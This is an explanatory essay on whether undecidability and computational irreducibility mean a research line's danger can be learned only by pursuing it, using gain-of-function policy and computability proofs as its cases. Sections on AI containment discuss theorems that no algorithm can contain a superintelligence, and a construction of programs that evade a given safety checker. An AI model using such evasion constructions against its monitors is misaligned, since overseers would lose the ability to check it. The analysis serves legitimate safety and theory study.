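# Undecidability and computational irreducibility as limits on predicting what a line of research will yield

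## What it would mean for a danger to be knowable only by doing the research

Undecidability and computational irreducibility are two ideas from the theory of computation, the mathematical study of what step-by-step procedures can do. A yes-or-no question is undecidable when no single procedure answers it correctly in every case. A process is computationally irreducible when nobody can compute its later states substantially faster than by going through its steps. Both ideas concern programs and processes, but some people also use them to argue that nobody can learn whether a line of research is dangerous except by pursuing it. If that is right, a committee that reviews research for danger before it starts is attempting something impossible, or at least something that takes as much work as the research.

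Here, a line of research means a set of related questions and experiments that a group could choose to pursue or not. Its yield is whatever knowledge, methods, materials or devices it produces, including harmful ones.

### A dispute over funding

Scientists and governments have argued since 2011 over experiments on how a virus might become more transmissible. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2019) recount the dispute in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. Supporters want the results so that health agencies know which changes to look for in wild viruses, while opponents think the experiments create risks instead of addressing them. On 20 July 2026, the US government restricted federal funding for such work. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars agencies from funding work with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial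 risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, if the work could also have serious consequences for society.

Each verb in that definition calls for a different kind of knowledge. A reviewer can usually tell from the proposal what a project seeks, but nobody knows what it achieves until someone has done the work. Judging a "substantial risk of achieving" therefore requires a forecast. The government leaves this first to the scientists, who must attest in writing before they apply whether their project meets the definition. If a project could produce one of the seven outcomes, an independent body reviews it. The government also planned for wrong forecasts. A scientist whose project turns out midway to meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. One who fails to recognise unanticipated dangerous work can lose access to federal life-science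 funding for up to five years.

Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the restrictions will weaken preparation for future outbreaks. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the reaction, scientists object that researchers will struggle to judge in advance whether an experiment breaks the rules. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such work, warns in the same article that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice.

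After a symposium in Washington on regulating pathogen research, the science policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. wrote that if people could accurately anticipate the results of proposed research, "we wouldn't need to do the research." He added that knowing the outcomes with any certainty is difficult and often impossible. He also reported that Lipsitch had described a class of work whose pandemic risks are unknown at the time and perhaps unknowable.

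Pielke's remark is plausible about results in full but weaker about danger, which is only one fact about the results. A virologist may not know which changes will make a virus spread more easily and still know that the experiment is designed to find some. Pielke's own essay opens with such a case. Before a new particle collider started up in New York, a committee concluded that its experiments could not destroy the Earth, though physicists still needed the collider to learn what the collisions would show. People also run experiments whose outcome they expect, to convince others or to obtain a material.

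Ignorance of the results also favours neither side. Some advocates of the work argue that because nobody can tell which research will pay off, society should do as much of it as possible. Pielke also assumes that nobody can tell, but he wants an exceedingly high bar. Researchers would have to show a path to benefits and that no risk-free method would give the same knowledge, and the host organisation would have to insure perhaps the first $500 billion of damage.

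### Two kinds of hazard

Accident hazard is harm that the work itself can cause while it is under way, such as an infected technician carrying a virus home. Researchers can estimate much of it from past records. In the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *When the poison is the antidote*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg goes through an estimate by Lipsitch and Galvani for virus laboratories. The accident rate is roughly 2 per 1,000 laboratory-years. If ten laboratories work for ten years, the chance of at least one laboratory-acquired infection is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. For influenza, the chance that such an infection starts an outbreak is at least 10%, so the chance that the whole programme starts one is at least about 1.8%.

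We can estimate the 18% without knowing what the experiments will find, but the 10% depends on the virus. If the work yields a strain that spreads better than anyone expected, the 10% is too low.

Knowledge hazard is harm that others can cause with what the research finds. The notion comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His category is broader and includes spoiled film endings, but its central cases are also knowledge hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or just the idea that a fission reaction could make a bomb.

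Sandberg, replying to a reader of his post, conceded that misuse is harder to estimate than accidents because it may happen far away and long after the research. Misuse also depends on who reads the research. Lewis and colleagues point out that information that is hazardous in the hands of a rogue state can be harmless in the hands of a terrorist who lacks the means to use it.

Knowledge hazard makes it harder to decide whether to pursue a line of research. Suppose a group wants to learn whether some alteration to a virus would defeat a vaccine. If it wouldn't, the group has lost some time, but if it would, the group has created the danger by discovering it, because the danger is the knowledge that the alteration works. Something close to this happened in 2001, when Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox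 is a relative of smallpox, and people argued at once over whether the paper should have been published. A group that finds an accident hazard in time can shut the laboratory, but a result is harder to contain once it is known.

Forecasting carries some of the same risk. Bostrom observed that an adversary must search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that drawing attention to a potent one shortens the search even when every fact involved is already public. Publishing a warning that a certain line of research would lead to a weapon is therefore slightly hazardous itself. The US policy partly allows for this, since the independent reviewers must report on their recommendations every year but withhold information that might compromise security.

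### The computing terms

A program is a finite list of steps that a machine can follow without judgement. A knitting pattern is close to one. It fits on a page, but an instruction such as "repeat until the sleeve measures 40 centimetres" can take days to follow.

A universal machine can run any program it is given. A phone is a fair example, since the same device can be a calculator, a map or a chess opponent depending on the app. Universality also means one program can take the text of another as input, so we can give a program the task of working out what another program will do.

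A program halts when it stops running. The instruction "Stir until the sauce thickens" halts if the cook added flour and goes on forever if the cook forgot it, and after ten minutes of stirring the cook may still not know which will happen. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. The other impossibility results that matter here build on this one. For example, the proof of Rice's theorem in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) shows that anyone who could decide some other question about what programs compute could also decide halting.

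A question about a class of cases is decidable if one procedure answers it correctly for every case and always stops. Whether a word appears in a printed dictionary is decidable, because the dictionary can be searched from beginning to end. A question is semi-decidable if a procedure eventually confirms every true "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Someone waiting at an unmarked stop to learn whether a bus ever comes is in this position, since a bus arriving would confirm that one comes, but no amount of waiting could confirm that one never will.

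*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) treats a program as something that performs a sequence of actions, some of which count as harmful. It proves that the question "does this program ever perform a harmful action?" is semi-decidable but undecidable. Anyone who runs a harmful program will eventually see the harmful act, but no procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, however long it runs.

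Computer scientists measure the length of a computation in steps, because its time in seconds depends on the machine. Adding the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time takes 99 additions. But the numbers form 50 pairs that each sum to 101 (1 and 100, 2 and 99, and so on), so a single multiplication gives the total, 5,050. A process is irreducible if it has no such shortcut.

The worst case is the hardest case in a class, and the typical case is the one that comes up most often under a stated way of sampling the class. If a commute takes half an hour on most days and two hours in a snowstorm, the worst case is two hours and the typical case is half an hour, though sampling only January mornings might give a different typical case. A problem is undecidable when no procedure gives the right answer in every case, but some procedure might still give the right answer for most of the programs that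 people actually write.

### The argument

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A line of research is like a program: a sequence of steps that somebody carries out and that leads to some yield.
2. Being dangerous is like a behavioural property, that is, a property that depends on what a program does and not on how its text is written.
3. No general method settles such properties, or no method settles them faster than running the program.
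4. So only pursuit reveals whether a line of research is dangerous.

Premise 1 is an analogy, and the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram, a proponent of irreducibility, has come close to drawing it himself. He argues that even people who know all the rules of a system may have no more efficient way to learn what it will do than to run it. In *Computation All the Way Down*, he describes this as "just doing the experiment so to speak."

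*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) defines a program as harmful if it enters certain pre-defined harmful states while it runs. This definition is a natural model for premise 2. For virus research, the harmful states could be the seven outcomes in the US policy, plus an escape from the laboratory. The definition fits knowledge hazard less well, because whether a finding does harm depends on what people outside the research later do with it.

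The word "or" in premise 3 joins two claims that need separate support. The claim that there is no general method rests on Rice's theorem, which *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarises as the result that any non-trivial property of the behaviour of programs is undecidable. The claim that there is no faster method rests on irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye's *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) proposes a formal definition of irreducibility and proves that no computation of an irreducible object's later state can be faster than the simulation itself. Rice's theorem covers a whole class of programs and implies nothing about how long an answer takes when one can be found. Irreducibility is a property of a single process, and it allows a correct answer that arrives late. An argument that switches between the two will reach a stronger conclusion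 than either supports.

Step 4 also assumes that pursuing the research reveals the danger, which premises 1 to 3 do not establish. Running a program reveals harm if it occurs, but can never show that a program that runs forever is safe. Laboratory results can also mislead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Gain-of-function research can't deliver pandemic predictions. Are there alternatives?* explains that the same mutation can have different effects in different strains of a virus, so a result from one strain may mislead researchers about the others. Lewis and colleagues describe a team that announced a new type of botulinum toxin, reported that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it, and withheld its sequence as too dangerous to publish. The team had done the research but still misjudged the danger, since tests by other laboratories that later obtained the strain contradicted the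 finding about the antitoxins.

### Three readings of the conclusion

"Only pursuit reveals the danger" can mean that nobody can do better than guess before the work starts. Premise 3 does not support this reading, under which a funder would have no use for review boards and would regard the scientists' written attestations as a formality. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that Rice's theorem rules out a machine that gives the right answer for every function, but not one that gives it for some particular function. In biology, Lewis and colleagues think that in many instances nobody could have predicted an information hazard, but that in others, perhaps including mousepox and the bird-flu experiments, somebody could have.

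On a more modest reading, a danger is knowable only by doing the research if people can estimate its odds beforehand but cannot be certain. This reading is the closest to Pielke's own words, and it does little to undermine advance review, because reviewers seldom ask for certainty. Under the US policy, research "has the potential" for an outcome when people with the relevant expertise would expect it with a non-trivial likelihood. This standard does not require high confidence, and it excludes outcomes that experts think possible but highly unlikely. It is still open to debate how good the experts' odds are and how a funder should treat wide uncertainty. Lewis and colleagues hold that uncertainty about the degree of hazard is usually a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it.

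Or it can mean that a correct prediction is possible, but only by going through as many steps as the research would take. This is the reading that irreducibility would support if premise 1 held. Even then "only pursuit" would not quite follow, because a simulation could take as many steps as the experiment without the risk of infecting anyone. A funder worried about accidents could sensibly pay for a simulation that took as long as the laboratory work and cost as much. The US government leaves purely computational research outside its ban unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. For knowledge hazard the advantage mostly disappears, because a simulation detailed enough to show that a particular change would make a virus deadly gives its owner the same knowledge as the experiment, and that knowledge can also leak from a computer.

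## What Rice's theorem says about programs and about danger

The claim that no general method can tell dangerous programs from safe ones rests on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The easiest proof builds on Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it halts. That proof and Turing's are both short, and this section goes through them because much of the disagreement about what the theorem means for danger depends on what they assume.

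### Why no procedure decides halting

A program can take the text of any program as input, including its own. Suppose a program D decides halting. Given the text p of any program and any input x, D always stops and returns "yes" if p halts on x and "no" if p runs forever. We can use D to write another program, G, which takes a text n and works as follows.

1. Run D(n, n) to find out whether program n halts when its input is its own text.
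2. If the answer is "yes", go round in a loop forever.
3. If the answer is "no", stop.

Let g be the text of G, and run G on g. If D(g, g) is "yes", G loops forever, so D was wrong. If D(g, g) is "no", G stops, so D was wrong again. In symbols:

G(g) halts ⇔ D(g, g) = "no" ⇔ G(g) does not halt.

This is a contradiction, so D cannot exist. The proof does not depend on how D works. D might read the text of p, run p for a while or search for a mathematical proof, and G would still lead to a contradiction.

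Halting is semi-decidable, because anyone who runs a halting program will eventually see it stop. Running forever is not even semi-decidable, as *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) explains. If some procedure confirmed every case of running forever, we could alternate steps between that procedure and the program itself. One of the two would eventually finish, and we would then know whether the program halts, but no procedure can decide this for every program.

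### Rice's theorem

Whether a program halts is only one fact about it. Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to nearly every fact about what programs compute.

The function a program computes maps each input to the program's output, and is undefined for inputs on which the program runs forever. A property is a set of such functions, for example the set containing only the function that squares every number. A property is non-trivial if some programs compute a function in the set and others do not. Rice's theorem states that if a property is non-trivial, no procedure decides for every program whether the function it computes has that property.

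To prove the theorem, suppose that a program R decides P. Let N be the function whose table is entirely blank, which a program computes if it runs forever on every input. We can assume that N is not in P, because if it is, we can work with the opposite property, which R also decides once we swap its answers. Because P is non-trivial, some program b has F(b) in P.

Suppose we want to know whether a given program a halts on a given input i. We write a new program t that does the following on an input j.

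1. Run a on i and throw away the result.
2. Run b on j and return the result.

If a halts on i, then t always gets to step 2 and returns whatever b would return, so F(t) = F(b), which is in P. If a runs forever on i, then t never gets past step 1 on any input, so F(t) = N, which is not in P. Therefore:

R(t) = "yes" ⇔ F(t) is in P ⇔ a halts on i.

R would let us decide halting, so R cannot exist. We never have to run t, since we only write its text and give it to R. In the squaring example, t squares its input if a halts on i and computes nothing if a doesn't.

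The theorem holds only under the conditions its proof uses. R must accept every program, because t contains an arbitrary program a. A checker for a narrower class of programs might never have to handle t.

P must also be a behavioural property, meaning one that depends only on the function the program computes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives having a description with at most 100 states as an example of a property outside the theorem, since anyone can check it by counting. Stopping within five steps is also outside the theorem, because two programs can compute the same function at different speeds.

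Finally, the proof applies only to an R that always stops and is always right, so it does not rule out a checker that is right about most programs or that sometimes returns "don't know".

### From halting to harm

In this form, Rice's theorem is about a program's outputs, but harm is something a program does. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) connect the two in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They suppose that a procedure, Harm, can decide for any program and input whether running the program would harm humans. They then define a program, HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I and has two instructions.

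1. Execute T on I.
2. Execute HarmHumans(), a program that harms humans and takes a finite time.

HaltHarm first runs the program T on the input I and then does harm. Running T is assumed to harm nobody, since T runs in isolation from the outside world, so HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I. If we could apply Harm to HaltHarm, we could decide whether T halts on I. No program can decide this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. HaltHarm is the program t from the proof of Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of b.

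Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted humans. They assume that such a machine could simulate any program and that its input could include anything a universal machine can execute. They conclude that no algorithm can contain it, meaning prevent it from acting when it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. Without the requirement to allow harmless acts, containment would be trivial, because keeping the machine switched off would prevent it from doing harm and require no computation.

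At one point the paper comes close to claiming that the only way to learn whether a line of research is dangerous is to pursue it. It argues that deciding whether a program is harmful must not itself harm anyone, so a solution has to simulate the program in isolation. The proof neither uses nor supports this argument. Some programs can be cleared just by reading their text, because they contain no instruction that acts on the outside world. The proof also rules out any perfect checker, whether it works by simulation or by reading.

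### A program that waits for a counterexample

Pérez-Acle gives an example that may look less contrived than HaltHarm because it uses one specific program instead of arbitrary ones. The program tests Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody has proved or refuted since the eighteenth century. It goes through the even numbers in order, starting at 4, and looks for two primes that add up to each. It finds 4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3, 8 = 3 + 5 and so on. If it ever reaches an even number for which no pair works, it performs a harmful act.

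Checking each number takes finite time, so the program never gets stuck on one. It does harm if and only if the conjecture is false.

Pérez-Acle tested a version of this program for 10 steps, 100 steps and so on up to a million. It passed every test, the longest of which covered every even number up to 2,000,004. No counterexample is known below 4 × 10¹⁸. For comparison, he tested a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, and the tests caught it at step 1,001. Tests can therefore catch a harmful act that comes early enough, but a clean run gives no information about later steps.

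If Goldbach's conjecture is false, anyone who watches the program for long enough will see it do harm. Otherwise the program will run forever without doing harm, but no finite run will prove that it is harmless.

A proof of the conjecture would show that the program is safe without anyone running it, and a counterexample found some other way would show that it is dangerous. Someone could also search by brute force safely, by replacing the harmful instruction with an instruction to stop. The altered program halts exactly when the original would have done harm. Running the original program is therefore not the only way to learn whether it is dangerous, and may never show that it is safe.

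### Running can reveal harm but cannot certify safety

Whether a program ever does harm is likewise semi-decidable but undecidable for the whole class of programs. No procedure can confirm the safety of every safe program, because HaltHarm is safe exactly when T runs forever, and no procedure can confirm this for every T that does.

Rice's theorem is a serious problem for the argument that only pursuit reveals danger. Running a program and watching it is a procedure, so the theorem covers it too. If running a program always settled whether it was harmful, harm would be decidable. Citing undecidability to show that no other method works therefore also shows that pursuit doesn't always work.

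Rice's theorem does not apply to programs that are sure to halt, and a defender of the argument might say these are the right comparison because research projects end. Whether such a program does harm on a given input is decidable, since one can run it to the end and check. The only remaining question is whether some method is faster than running the program, which is a matter of computing time rather than undecidability.

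Running a program can reveal harm only if a finite observation can confirm it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem, a relative of Rice's theorem, makes this precise. If a property of what programs compute is semi-decidable, then a function has the property exactly when some finite part of it does. A finite part keeps finitely many of the function's values and is undefined on all other inputs.

The proof again turns on programs that run forever. Take any program a and input i.

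- Suppose that a function f has the property, but that filling in some of its blanks gives a function h that lacks it. We write a program that computes f while running a on i alongside, and that switches to computing h if a halts. This program has the property exactly when a runs forever on i.
- Suppose instead that f has the property but no finite part of f does. We write a program that, on input number j, first runs a on i for j steps. If a has not halted by then, the program computes f(j), and otherwise it loops forever. If a never halts, the program computes all of f and has the property. If a does halt, it computes only a finite part of f and lacks the property.

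In both cases, a procedure that confirmed the property would also confirm that a runs forever, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for observable actions. A finite record can show that a program has broken a prohibition, since nothing the program does later can undo the violation, but it can never show that the program will always comply, because the next step may be the forbidden one. He also shows that some requirements are harder to check than a simple prohibition.

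| Requirement | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden act | Yes | No |
| Publish the same sequence whichever of two secrets the program received | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program exposes only some of its failures. If two runs are compared to check for leaked secrets, one might publish a number and the other nothing. That may be a leak, or the second run may just be slow and about to publish the same number. Similarly, an observer who has waited a year for a program to answer a request cannot rule out that the answer will arrive tomorrow, and a program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next one.

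### All programs and one program

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that an argument similar to the one about superintelligence would seem to show that all programs are unpredictable. Yet a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes is easy to predict. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers who cannot check arbitrary programs can still reason about the particular program they have written.

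This objection is correct about the theorem, and the definition of "decidable" supports a stronger version of it. Whether the Goldbach program ever does harm is a single yes-or-no question. One procedure prints "yes" and stops, and another prints "no" and stops. One of them gives the right answer, so the question is decidable, although nobody knows which procedure that is.

The same method works for any finite list. Three programs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of yes-or-no answers, and a procedure that looks up its answers in the correct set decides the question for all three. The question can be undecidable only for an infinite class of programs, because no finite table covers it.

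A question can be decidable even when nobody knows the answer. Calling the danger of one named line of research undecidable misuses the term. The answer may be unknown or very hard to find, but showing this takes evidence about that line of research, which Rice's theorem does not provide.

Alfonseca and colleagues make much the same point using busy beavers, which are a kind of Turing machine, the simple imaginary computer on which Turing based his proof. A busy beaver starts with a blank tape and halts after leaving as many symbols on it as any halting machine with the same number of internal states. There are finitely many machines for any given number of states, so a table of the right answers exists. But no single procedure picks out the busy beavers for every number of states, and the procedures have to become more complex without limit as the number grows. When Alfonseca and colleagues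 wrote, the five-state case was still open because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody could prove that they did. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the last of them in 2024.

They also observe that people run billions of programs every day without any formal guarantee, confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They think it less obvious that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, because it is harder to assume anything about the eventual behaviour of machines that adapt through learning. Their proof, however, assumes that such a machine could run any program. If a single machine can receive arbitrary programs as input, then the question of what it will do with each input is again about an infinite class of programs. CSER answers that engineers could build the machine so that it does not execute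 arbitrary subroutines. It adds that a person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, but people hardly call humans unpredictable in principle for that reason.

CSER's case is weaker where it suggests that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The Goldbach program is a few lines long, and its outcome is unpredictable at least for now. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences, which are a great potential source of risk, but it objects to the claim that computability theory makes prediction impossible.

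A single program can, however, defeat a particular checker. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, consider a checker that may return "don't know" but is never wrong. They write a program that runs this checker on the program's own text. If the checker returns "always halts", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A checker that is never wrong cannot return "always halts", because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines.

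So people can see that a certain program will halt, but the trusted checker can never confirm it. Panigrahy and Sharan prove a similar result for checkers that give well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite verdicts. The program contains a copy of the particular checker it defeats, and a different checker might easily confirm that it halts. The proof therefore doesn't suggest that human reasoning is beyond machines in general, and Panigrahy and Sharan don't conclude that it is.

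### Checks that refuse some safe programs

Programmers work around Rice's theorem with conservative checks, which never pass a dangerous program but reject some safe ones or leave them undecided.

The most familiar example is a type checker. Before a program runs, the type checker sorts the program's values into types, such as numbers and words, and rejects the program if any line would add a number to a word. A program containing the instruction "if 1 equals 2, add 5 to 'cat'" would run without error, because 1 never equals 2 and so the addition never happens. A typical type checker rejects it anyway, because it checks every instruction without working out which ones will run.

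Pérez-Acle describes several stricter systems. The eBPF verifier rejects any small program that people want to add to the kernel, the core of an operating system, unless it can prove the program safe. With proof-carrying code, programmers must supply a proof of safety with their program. Checking a proof is quick, but finding one may take forever, so the burden falls on the person who wants the program to run. A runtime monitor blocks a forbidden act when the program attempts it, without predicting whether it will.

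He also states what a conservative check needs. Let O be the set of programs that the check is obliged to accept, P the set of all safe programs and A the set that it actually accepts. The check does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P,

so that it accepts everything it must and nothing dangerous. Undecidability rules out a perfect check when O = P, that is, when somebody insists on accepting every safe program. If the only obligation is to accept programs that load a number and return it, a look at the text is enough.

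A review board could similarly refuse every project that fits a certain description, including harmless ones. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, but it is hard to find a description that covers every dangerous project without covering most of the useful ones.

A cautious check can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude check on small machines, for which he could also work out the exact answer. The check accepted a machine only if the forbidden act appeared nowhere in its description. It never accepted a dangerous machine, but it accepted only 71.9% of the safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five. A better check would reject fewer safe machines, since an exact check exists for machines this small.

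Engineers can avoid some of this difficulty by planning how they will check a program before they write it. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, agree that no procedure can verify an arbitrary AI system. But they propose building systems from a finite set of parts proven to have the desired property, combined only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way also has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems.

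One of their examples is an output filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output of the AI system and replaces any that fails the check with a harmless substitute. For instance, if a system that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat returns a number above 1, the filter replaces it with 1. The filter works for any system that always produces an output for the judge to check.

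The condition that a system always finishes is easy to break. A simple neural network performs a fixed number of calculations and always finishes, but an agent that keeps calling the network until it meets some goal may never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore require a limit on the number of rounds. The filter guarantees only that the outputs satisfy the judge, and the researchers admit that writing the judge is the main practical difficulty, because somebody must first define what counts as an acceptable output.

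*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* objects that restricting systems to finite machines that always halt gives a guarantee for only one machine at a time. It relies on Trakhtenbrot's theorem, which implies that no procedure can confirm every statement that is true of all finite structures. It also shows that no algorithm can determine, for every system that rewrites its own code, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. This objection is fair when someone checks a system once and then lets it change freely. It does not apply to a system that rebuilds itself only from the proven parts, because their proof covers every version.

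Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that formal verification could ever handle a superintelligence, since it works only for highly restricted classes of programs. CSER is more hopeful and cites a proof that an operating system was correctly implemented. An operating system is a large and useful program, so the restriction is less severe than it sounds, though an operating system is still far from the superintelligence that Alfonseca and colleagues have in mind.

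No conservative check can certify every safe program, however much its designers improve it. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a safe program that a given check will miss. The program searches for a certificate from the check that the program itself is safe, and does harm if it finds one. If the check never passes a dangerous program, no such certificate exists, so the program searches forever and is safe, but the check cannot certify it.

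He built such programs for four simple checks, and each was only 938 to 949 characters longer than the check it evaded. A designer can add the missing program to the list of accepted ones, but the enlarged check will miss another. If only finitely many safe programs were missing, the designer could add them all and get a procedure that confirms every safe program, which is impossible. So every conservative check of this kind misses infinitely many safe programs.

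## Computational irreducibility and the cost of a correct prediction

Whether a program does harm within T steps is decidable, since anyone can run it for that long and check. But a prediction is of little use if it takes as much computation as the process it predicts.

### Why a perfect checker cannot be fast

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that reads a program's text instead of running it cannot be both always right and fast on every program. Suppose a checker D takes the text of any program and a limit T, and always returns the correct verdict on whether the program does harm within T steps. We can then write a program d that works as follows.

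1. Run D on the text of d itself, with the limit T.
2. If the verdict is "harmful", stop without doing harm.
3. If the verdict is "safe", do harm at once.

If D finishes early enough for d to act on the verdict, the verdict is wrong. Since D is never wrong, it must take so long that the limit runs out first. Let s be the number of steps D takes to judge d. Running D inside another program multiplies s by some constant c, and d needs a few steps of its own, k in all. Leaving out the small cost of reading the input,

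c × s + k ≥ T, and therefore s ≥ (T − k) / c.

The constant c depends on D and on the kind of computer but not on T, so making the limit T ten times larger gives the checker roughly ten times the work. The program d stays short because it contains only D, a few instructions and the number T, and a limit of a billion steps takes only 30 binary digits to write.

The same argument proves the time hierarchy theorem, which states that machines can solve more problems when given enough extra time. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye note that for inputs of size n, a machine can compute some functions in about n² log² n steps that no machine can compute in about n².

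This result is the closest the theory of computation comes to proving that we can find out whether a line of research is dangerous only by pursuing it. Unlike Rice's theorem, it concerns a question that running the program always answers, and no method that is correct for every program can answer it much faster.

This result covers only the worst case. When Pérez-Acle tested random programs instead of ones built to defeat a checker, a short run usually gave the right verdict. A checker can also be fast if it sometimes returns "don't know", as conservative checks do. Moreover, d defeats only D, and a different checker might identify d quickly. Anyone who knows that D is always right can also conclude that d is safe, because the limit passes before d can act.

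Real computers have finite memory, which makes every question about them decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states, so after 2ᵐ steps it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat the same loop forever. If it has done no harm by then, it never will. For a machine with just 300 bits, 2ᵐ is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same self-referential trick shows that a checker that is always right can need on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of these machines.

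### Wolfram's claim about ordinary processes

Somebody has to build the program d around the checker it defeats, but Stephen Wolfram's claim covers processes that nobody designed to be difficult. In Wolfram Science's *History [of computational irreducibility]*, he dates the idea to 1984, after he had failed to find formulas for the patterns that some very simple programs produce. He published it in 1985 and developed it in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) quotes his statement in the book that predicting an irreducible system takes "as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself."

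Wolfram distinguishes irreducibility from chaos, in which a small error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is worthless. A chaotic process can still have a formula. Suppose that each number in a sequence comes from the previous one by the rule

xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ).

If the first number is x₀ = sin²θ, then xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ). Any error in θ doubles at every step, so the process is chaotic, but we can use the formula to find the thousandth number without calculating the 999 before it. Irreducibility is supposed to rule out such shortcuts even when we know the starting point and the rules perfectly.

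His reason is what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He believes that almost any process that is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those of any other process. If so, a forecaster's brain or computer is at best as computationally sophisticated as the system it studies, and cannot systematically work out what the system will do before the system does it.

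This reasoning has a gap, because two machines can compute exactly the same things and still differ greatly in speed. Zwirn and Delahaye give the example of checking whether a word reads the same backwards. On a Turing machine with one tape, the number of steps grows with the square of the word's length, but with two tapes it grows only in proportion to the length. So even if weather and computers are equally sophisticated, a computer might compute tomorrow's weather in fewer steps than the atmosphere takes to produce it. Tabatabaei Ghomi also objects that Wolfram neither defines "as many steps" precisely nor proves the claim.

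Wolfram's 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?* applies the idea to whether artificial intelligence could eventually answer every open question in science. His answer is "inevitably and firmly no", because an AI has to compute its predictions too. He adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that are predictable with limited effort, and that scientists mostly study these. His answer is therefore compatible with an AI that answers most of the questions people care about.

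### Rule 90 and Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black or white cells that change in steps. A cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours at the previous step. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Each rule is named after the binary number its outcomes form, with 1 for black and 0 for white.

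| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under Rule 90, a cell turns black when exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Starting from a single black cell, the rule draws a pattern of nested triangles, and there is a shortcut for finding any cell's colour. A cell is black exactly when an odd number of routes lead down to it from the starting cell, with each step moving down one row and one place left or right. For example, a route that ends two places to the right after six steps has four steps right and two left. The number of ways to arrange them is the binomial coefficient C(6,4) = 15, which is odd, so the cell is black.

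For large numbers, we can tell whether C(n,k) is odd without calculating it. It is odd exactly when, in binary, k has no 1 in a place where n has a 0. Six is 110 and four is 100, so C(6,4) is odd. To find the colour of a cell at step one million, we compare two numbers of at most 20 binary digits. Running the automaton to that step takes about a trillion cell updates, because the pattern grows two cells wider at every step.

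Rule 30 has a table just as short, and from the same single black cell it produces a pattern that looks random over most of its width. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, wrote that nobody knew a shortcut for finding the colour of any chosen cell. But nobody had proved that none exists. Someone who had never heard of binomial coefficients might miss the shortcut for Rule 90 and think that it had to be run step by step too.

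### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 110

Matthew Cook proved in a 2004 paper that Rule 110 is universal, so with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation. Therefore, no procedure can tell, for every starting row, whether a computation encoded in that row will ever finish.

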